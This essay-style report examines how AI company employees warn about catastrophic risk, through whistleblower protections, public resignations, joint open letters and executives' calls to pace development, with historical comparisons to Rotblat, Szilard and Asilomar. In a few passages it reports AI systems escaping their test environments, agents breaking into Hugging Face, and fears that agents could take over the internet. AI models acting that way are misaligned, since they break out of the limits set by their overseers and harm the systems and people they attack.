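The security objection is harder to answer because an employee who reveals how to make a model help with a biological weapon may cause the harm she fears. Even a confidential report puts the information on another computer that someone could break into. SB 53 partly addresses this risk by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to consider security before passing them on. The risk is a good reason to limit who may receive technical details, but it does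 not justify punishing someone for telling a regulator that the danger exists.

Employees will also make mistakes, especially when they see only part of the evidence. Suppose only one report in 50 reveals a serious danger, and each takes $200,000 to investigate. The authorities would then spend $10 million for each real danger they find, which is 1% of the damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm to companies from delays and unfair suspicion. Still, they suggest a confidential system can be worthwhile even if most reports are wrong. A mistaken public accusation does more harm, because a later correction may not restore the company's reputation.

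Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill strikes a sensible balance by protecting warnings of danger only when the danger is substantial and specific, and only when the warning is made inside the company or to the government. They accept that the bill probably won't protect warnings of "highly speculative future harms." That could exclude many warnings about AGI, such as an employee's warning that the next few generations of models will be impossible to control. She could still say so publicly, but she would risk losing her job.

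Gitau and colleagues would also protect insiders who go public if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. The case for this is strong if the regulator lacks the power to act. An official who receives the engineer's report may agree that the model is unsafe but be unable to stop the company from using it because the company has broken no rule. Public pressure might then be the only way to change the company's decision. But the protection could also cover an engineer who misread the test, so the law should require her to have reasonable grounds for her warning and to reveal no more technical detail than necessary.

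## What happens when a researcher resigns and warns the public?

Few laws protect an employee who takes a concern about AGI to the press, so some researchers resign first and speak afterwards. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to problems in an organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by objecting, which he called voice. A shop notices when a customer leaves because it loses a sale, but an AI company with plenty of applicants may barely notice one researcher's exit unless she explains why she left.

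A public resignation combines exit with voice. It frees the researcher to speak and can show that she is sincere, but she loses her inside access and any say in what the company releases. Hirschman also noticed that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

### A departure that took years to matter

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he left on Christmas Eve. He gave no public warning. By his own account, written four decades later, security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The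 project tested a bomb seven months after he left.

After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics and began to campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in which eleven prominent scientists and thinkers warned about nuclear war. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private. Historians often credit these meetings with helping to prepare the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, almost nineteen years after he left Los Alamos. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

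Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did nothing to slow the bomb. It gave him moral authority later, but Bertrand Russell led the work on the Russell-Einstein Manifesto without ever having worked on the bomb. Rotblat's influence came mainly from decades of organising. A treaty came nineteen years after he left, and an AI researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years can't wait that long.

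### Four departures from AI companies

Researchers who leave AI companies can reach the public much faster than Rotblat did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of their warnings, including the four below.

| Who left | Warning | New facts about the company | Known cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | General AI may be much nearer than he had thought; he put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20% | None | His job, at the age of 75 | Wide news coverage; a joint statement on extinction four weeks later |
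| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | His team had struggled to get computing power | Unknown; he joined Anthropic the same month | 6.1 million views; OpenAI disbanded his team and set up a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The world was in peril from several linked crises | None | Unknown | About 1 million views in two days; some mockery |
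| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" | Executives sounded more afraid in private than in public | His Anthropic equity, none of which had vested | More than 150 million views; calls for action in Congress |

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, was by far the most eminent of the four. He said Google had acted responsibly, and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. His warning drew on his understanding of the technology, not on private facts. Altman and Amodei signed the later statement on extinction, but a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, had organised it, so Hinton's departure may have made little difference.

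Leike had a more specific complaint. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company had publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When he wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, readers could compare his complaint with that promise. Within two weeks OpenAI set up a safety committee, whose members included Altman. It is hard to say how much Leike contributed to this, because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had resigned the same week, and Vox exposed the company's exit agreements on the day Leike posted.

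Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. His resignation letter, which Gizmodo quotes, warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" but left them mostly undefined. PC Gamer made fun of the letter's footnotes, its closing poem and his plan to study poetry. He may have had good reasons for leaving, but it was hard to tell from the quoted passages what he wanted Anthropic to do differently.

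### What Coxon alleged

Coxon was 27 and much less senior than the other three. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, many of the best-known researchers who had left with warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared. He told the magazine he definitely regretted that work.

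He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after giving the story to the *Wall Street Journal*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought many more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there only for the money or had not considered the stakes, and that leaks had made candid discussion at OpenAI difficult. At Anthropic, he said, staff debated the danger openly but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

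He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular safety failure. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners. He told Axios he feared it would have to cut corners later, under pressure to keep up. His praise for Anthropic is consistent with his post if he thinks that racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully a company does it.

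A secret discovery did not make him leave either. He told TIME that progress was speeding up and not under control, and his examples were AI's recent results in mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in, both already public. The closest he came to revealing a private fact was saying that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* expressed astonishment at how large the reaction was to "not-at-all breaking" news.

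Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is a reasonable criticism of the post as advice to ordinary readers, but Coxon did propose measures for companies and governments. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* quotes him as writing that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told TIME that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to speed up the use of powerful internal models to develop their successors.

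### Why his colleagues' agreement mattered

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", about four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* misreported the estimate as under 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautions that it is only one person's judgment, and plenty of serious researchers think the risk is far lower.

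Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, posted a longer account in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. He thought they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they expect less responsible rivals to misuse the technology or build it less safely. He wrote that existing methods can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. The plan, insofar as he thought there was one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

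Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that it built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. This reply did not address Hubinger's point about the missing plan. Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, current AI had little chance of gaining the power to do what he feared.

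Coxon's most quoted claim was about what AI developers believe. His colleagues could confirm that from direct knowledge, though nobody can confirm that AI will kill everyone. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so a sceptic might have wondered how well he knew the senior staff, but Hubinger was one of them. Hubinger is also hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee, because Anthropic still pays him to work on the problem. He admitted the lack of a plan while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he was more likely to be sincere, although Amodei's warnings had probably made it safer for Hubinger to speak.

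The computer scientist Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he does not believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, and the replies did not change his mind. But they angered him because the companies were carrying on with something that their own staff considered so dangerous, and he called a boycott of their products "a good start". A warning can therefore turn people against an AI company without persuading them that AGI will cause a catastrophe.

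The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argues that Congress listened to Coxon, after ignoring earlier warnings, because Hubinger replied to him. KSL also reports that the post gained attention after Hubinger commented. But Coxon attributed the attention to timing, since several AI models had recently escaped their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that opposition to data centres had become widespread in 2026, so many people were already unhappy with the industry. Luck may have mattered too. In what economists call an information cascade, people endorse a claim because many others already have, so a post that happens to do well early can spread widely whether or not it is true.

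These explanations are compatible, and the four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each explanation contributed. Hubinger's reply probably did more to stop journalists and politicians from dismissing Coxon than to attract millions of readers.

### What the resignation changed

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. One Republican wanted a special session on AI. A Democrat proposed a select committee, and another promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. But House Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

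The News International credits the resignation with uniting senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. Its article appeared four days after Coxon's post, so the senators had probably already been working on the bill.

*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that company heads Amodei, Altman and Musk also responded, agreeing within days that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon may have hastened this, but Anthropic had asked for a way to coordinate a pause in June, and more than 1,100 AI employees had signed a letter about slowing down in July. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and, later that month, signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps.

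On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the Council's speaker had asked Coxon to appear, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send staff after her office warned that it could subpoena them. The companies' representatives had more recent inside knowledge than the former employees, but *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they could not say how big the risk was. The hearing suggests that an outside authority can make up for some of the access a researcher loses by resigning, by questioning people who still have it.

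Coxon's resignation clearly prompted the statements by Hubinger and Marks, who were replying to it, and almost certainly led to his invitation to testify. It probably prompted many of the calls for action in Congress, since politicians shared the post as they made them. The evidence that it led to the Senate bill or the executives' support for a slowdown is much weaker. A participant's account of changing position because of the post, or drafts showing that senators began work on the bill after 8 September, would strengthen the case.

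### The next person in the job

A company that loses a worried researcher will usually hire a replacement, who may worry less. If one in five qualified applicants shares her concern, replacing five such researchers leaves the company with four fewer worried employees on average. Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Coxon found his colleagues there more fatalistic. They had accepted that the race would go on and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Rotblat later thought most of his colleagues had stayed at Los Alamos out of scientific curiosity, and that some had feared for their careers.

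How much the replacement matters depends on the job. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so an equally skilled but less worried replacement would do little harm to safety. A safety researcher's resignation may do more harm, unless they continue the work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic.

Suppose a safety researcher who stays would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points more than her replacement would, and a good law would lower it by one percentage point. Resigning is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of that law by more than one percentage point, because 1% of one point is 0.01 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate how a warning with only a small chance of changing the law could outweigh the loss of a careful employee. However, the calculation assumes that she has to resign to be heard, and Hubinger and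 Marks warned the public without resigning.

### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over AI safety since 2023. It drew far more views than Leike's post in 2024 or Sharma's letter, which came seven months before Coxon's resignation. Sharma's letter attracted much less attention than Leike's post, which may be because the public was tiring of such warnings or because the letter was the vaguest of the three. The view counts show no steady decline in attention, but they don't measure whether people believed the warnings.

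Failed predictions may do more harm than repetition. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. The anonymous Democrat who disagreed with Coxon said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, critics will probably quote Coxon's "end of the decade" against the next person to resign, even though he wrote only that AI could kill everyone by then.

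Each new resignation also adds less evidence if the person leaving has read the same arguments and watched the same public incidents as those who left before. New facts from inside the company would add much more, but confidentiality agreements usually prevent departing researchers from sharing them.

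## What changes when many employees speak together?

An AI company can replace one researcher who resigns, and its defenders can call her disgruntled. It is harder to replace or discredit several hundred employees who make the same complaint without resigning. But someone has to sign a joint statement first, and colleagues who agree with one another may all wait for someone else to do it.

### Why people who agree stay silent

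In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained this kind of waiting with a threshold model. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose five employees all think their company is moving too fast. One will sign a letter about it even if nobody else has, the second will sign once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. Each signature leads to the next until all five have signed.

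If the second employee is slightly more cautious and waits for two signatures instead of one, the first employee signs and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. The average threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the number of signatures falls from five to one. A journalist who saw that letter would probably conclude that the other four employees were content. When all five sign, a journalist could instead overestimate their discontent, since the last employee signed only after everyone else had.

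An organiser can help by letting people sign anonymously. She checks that each signer works at the company, perhaps by looking at a staff badge, but publishes only the employer's name. The second employee may then be willing to sign earlier, because his manager cannot easily punish him, and his signature still counts towards his colleagues' thresholds. Anonymity makes the letter somewhat less credible, because readers have to trust the organiser's checks and someone who risks little by signing gives weaker evidence of sincerity.

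Publishing every name at once can get employees to speak publicly even if none of them becomes braver. The organiser collects signatures in private and promises to release the letter only if all five employees sign. Each then knows she will be named alongside four colleagues or not at all, which is enough for even the most cautious of them. The method fails if the organiser cannot reach enough people, or if managers hear about the draft and discourage staff from signing.

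*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI employees published on 28 July 2026, let people sign anonymously, and its organisers probably collected signatures in advance. A copy of that day's list has 1,134 signers (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), which would have been hard to gather in a few hours. Of these, 267 (24%) withheld their names, as did six of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024.

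### Three letters compared

Those two letters and a third, on military uses of AI, differ in what the signers wanted and who could grant it.

| Letter | Signers | Demand | Employers' response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 current and former staff, 11 of them from OpenAI | AI companies should accept four principles on criticism and disclosure | OpenAI welcomed debate and said it already had ways to raise concerns | No frontier AI company appears to have accepted all four |
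| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | About 225 at first and nearly 900 later, from Google and OpenAI | Both companies should refuse two military uses of their models | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon | Staff supported Anthropic in court and wrote further letters |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch and 1,324 within days | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Executives called for a slowdown; Congress had passed no law on pacing by early December |

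The signers of *A Right to Warn* wanted each AI company to promise four things:

1. It would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking their equity.
2. It would give staff an anonymous way to report such risks to the board, regulators and independent experts.
3. It would let current and former staff discuss them in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

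The employees argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts. Critics complained that the employees gave few details of any danger they had seen. But the employees needed the freedom they were asking for before they could safely disclose examples that might have persuaded companies to grant it.

Companies have come closest to accepting the first principle. But OpenAI had promised to drop its non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared, so Vox's reporting deserves more credit than the signers.

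The open letter *We Will Not Be Divided* grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The signers thought the Pentagon was making each company fear that another would give in. They wrote that this tactic could work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They had noticed the threshold problem and were trying to solve it for companies as well as for staff.

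The Decoder reported nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google in the letter's early days. According to Fortune (2026), the total later reached nearly 900. The companies still did not take a common position. Hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

Employees of the rival companies then filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal case. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* describes a later letter from more than 560 Google staff, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers. They asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work because harmful uses could happen on secret networks without their knowledge. Google was reportedly close to a deal for classified work at the time.

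*Pacing the Frontier* had more signers and a less confrontational demand. It said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

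The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. Within days, Willison put the number of signers at 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. They also don't show how many employees disagreed with the letter, since some had probably not seen it.

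### How much should a letter demand?

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the *Pacing the Frontier* statement existed but thought it played down the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he suspected that readers would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking into other companies, while many signers meant AIs that could replace humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." By his account, experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or at least 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, it would look bad for them to open a joint statement by saying it could make commutes much better.

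Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording in places, but thought the organisers were right to leave it ambiguous. The word "stop" would have lost them many signatures, and "pace" let people support preparations without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The signers' comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and thought that companies must coordinate to slow down. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, did not favour stopping and looked forward to many superintelligent AIs living alongside people. Their colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. At least one of them would probably not have signed a more specific letter.

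A government can satisfy a short, vague request with little effort. An official could fund a study of pacing, announce that the request had been met, and still leave every company free to race. Another critic, Tim Fist, pointed out that the signers had not specified what an intervention would involve or given lawmakers conclusive evidence that it was needed.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of a letter's value, as a rough calculation shows. If a vague letter with 1,100 signers has a 20% chance of producing a research programme that would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit is 0.02 points. A letter demanding a strict speed limit might attract only 100 signers and have a 2% chance of success. If the limit would lower the risk by two points, the expected benefit is 0.04 points, twice as much. The real numbers are unknown, and a vague letter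 may also make a specific one easier to organise later.

Organisers could get some of both benefits by asking everyone to sign a short statement and then letting them endorse stronger ones, anonymously if they wished. Readers would learn how many signers wanted better tools, how many wanted a slowdown now and how many wanted a ban. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had public comments from 70 signers, about 6% of the total. These comments suggest the range of views but not how common each was.

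### Why is it easier to call for a slowdown than to slow down?

OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic also endorsed the letter. Neither endorsement committed the company to slowing down. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September by the sponsors of three state AI laws, asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

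OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further than the letter he had signed, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

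On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal with fanatical persistence. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

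Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

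*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis followed that evening. The sequence resembles Granovetter's model, with each executive's support making the next one's safer. But the executives also had common reasons to speak. Berkowitz suggests that embracing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI.

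An executive who publicly supports a slowdown gives up little if rivals do the same, but the company can lose its lead if they don't. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each company then scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

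This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called the AI companies' situation in July. More signatures cannot solve it, because a company that is sure its rival will slow down still gains by racing. A two-point penalty for racing would solve it. A company would then score higher by slowing down whatever its rival did, getting 3 instead of 2 if the rival slowed down and 0 instead of −1 if the rival raced. Somebody must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty, which helps explain why employees turned to the government. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind them all at the same time.

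The model assumes that racing is worth more to a company that does it alone. An executive who thought that winning the race would kill everyone, including the winner, should value racing alone far less. Amodei's position is more complicated, because he thinks democracies would face serious danger if they slowed down by more than their lead over China.

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and wrote that otherwise their calls were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. A prisoner's dilemma gives even a sincere company a reason to refuse, so refusal would not prove his charge. It is still reasonable to expect sincere companies to take steps that do not depend on their rivals, as Anthropic did by admitting outside evaluators.

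### How Washington responded

On 13 September, President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that he said the next day that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) explains that he saw AI mainly as a contest with China. She describes Congress as divided and thinks it unlikely to pass a significant safety law before a major incident.

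Foreign governments gave the executives little help. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the plan as an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments ruled out halting AI. Trump and the Chinese media each suspected that a slowdown would favour the other side. This mutual suspicion makes an agreement harder to reach, but it is also a reason to want one that both countries can verify.

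The calls may still have had some effect. Later in September Trump signed a voluntary agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. It is unclear how much the letter or the executives contributed to either measure, because the Hugging Face break-in had separately given governments reasons to act.

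Amodei published this second essay at the end of November. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. One possible limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

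In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the proposal but thought it too weak. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law could not provide enough time. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If they are right about how long alignment will take, Amodei's limit on slowing down rules out a long enough slowdown unless China agrees to one.

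Four months after the letter, its signers had a voluntary accord, several bills and the support of leading executives, but no law that would make a company slow down.

### Is a letter that the chief executive signs still dissent?

*A Right to Warn* was an act of dissent, because the signers wanted promises that their employers had not made. *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to classify. An Anthropic employee who signed it did so alongside her chief executive and several of the company's founders. She objected to government inaction and to the race among companies, but not to any decision of her own managers. Her signature was weak evidence of her conviction, since she risked little by signing and might even have felt awkward refusing.

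Others may have taken more of a risk by signing. Google and Meta were not among the first companies to endorse the letter, but 62 people from Meta signed it on the first day. Those who withheld their names may have feared their employers or only wanted to avoid attention online.

Jacob Coxon and Amodei signed the same statement. Six weeks later, Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Both men could sign because doing so didn't require them to agree on whether the companies should already be slowing down, which they later disagreed about.

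A chief executive's signature can still make a letter more effective, because a fear shared by the head of the company is hard to dismiss as the obsession of a few junior researchers. A reader of Mowshowitz's first post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that such letters are useful because they give officials cover to act. But executives' support also makes the letter easier to portray as corporate lobbying. Employees who want their independence to be clear could add a demand that their own executives would find inconvenient, such as publishing every failed safety test.

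### Szilard's petition

Another reader of the same post expected *Pacing the Frontier* to have little influence on the government, and compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. The best known of these was Leo Szilard's petition. His warning to President Roosevelt had helped start the atomic bomb project, and six years later, in July 1945, he was working at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago and trying to restrain the bomb's use. His first draft condemned atomic bombs as a ruthless means of destroying cities, and 59 scientists signed it. He then softened the wording, and 70 people, including Szilard, signed the final version of 17 July.

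Leo Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Truman never saw the petition. Szilard had sent it through official channels because the project was secret, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August. It was still in the War Department when the United States bombed Hiroshima five days later. Robert Oppenheimer had not let it circulate at Los Alamos. After the war, the Army refused to let Szilard publish it.

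The signers were not a tiny minority. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, though the wording of the question left unclear what such a demonstration would destroy. Groves and his superiors could ignore these opinions because they already had almost everything they needed from the scientists.

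### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They promised to postpone two kinds of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

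As far as anyone knows, the scientists they addressed complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. They agreed that nobody should yet carry out the most dangerous experiments. The next year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

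Berg succeeded with 11 signatures and Szilard failed with 70, though both groups made specific demands, so neither the number of signatures nor the precision of the demands was decisive. Berg's group asked for a pause that they and their readers could carry out themselves, whereas Szilard's signers needed the agreement of a president at war. Unlike Szilard, Berg could publish his letter. Biologists also had good reason to expect that colleagues would find out if someone broke the pause, since researchers build their careers on published results.

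It helped that the pause was temporary and required scientists to give up little. It covered only some experiments, and the scientists who proposed it had called for a meeting to decide what should happen next. Few biologists had a commercial stake in the technique, as Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, did not yet exist. The pause held only among scientists who worked in the open. In 1974 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

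AI companies share some of Berg's advantages. Only a few of them train the most capable models, and their leaders can stop a training run without asking a president. But the companies have far more money at stake than the biologists did, and they can test new models internally for months without publishing anything. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for the companies that admit them to break a pause in secret.

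Employees who petition the government are closer to Szilard's position, although they can publish their demands. They could move closer to Berg's by naming a kind of experiment, such as letting a new model train its successor without human review, and promising not to run it until outside evaluators have agreed on how to do it safely.

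## Can employees who stay change what their company does?

Employees can promise not to run a dangerous experiment, but their managers may give the work to someone else. Their influence depends on how hard they are to replace and on whether the people in charge listen to them.

### Where employees' power comes from

Few people know how to train the largest AI models, and those who leave can strengthen a competitor or start one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Executives who remember such losses may give in to their staff before anyone threatens to resign.

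People who turn down a job also have some of this power. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected why they did so. Once a few have, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing his own account, but it describes an easy way to put pressure on a rival.

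Employees also control the details of the work. A manager can order a safety test, but the engineers who run it decide how hard to look for failures and how plainly to describe them. Some employees can argue with senior leaders directly. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one such dispute, which began with a preview of a company blog post on AI policy.

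A threat to leave works only if the departures would cost the company more than meeting the demand. Suppose each departure costs $5 million in lost work and recruitment. Twenty people could make the company drop a contract worth up to $100 million, but it would take 200 to win a delay that costs $1 billion. Two real cases show how much the cost of meeting a demand matters.

### Google and Project Maven

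In 2017 Google agreed to help with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Most employees learned of the contract in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

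On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with the military in other areas.

The signers won despite being less than 5% of the workforce, partly because their demand would cost Google little. Google put the contract's value at $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's 2017 revenue. Internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, but even that was small for Google. A reputation for building weapons could also have deterred many of the engineers it wanted to hire.

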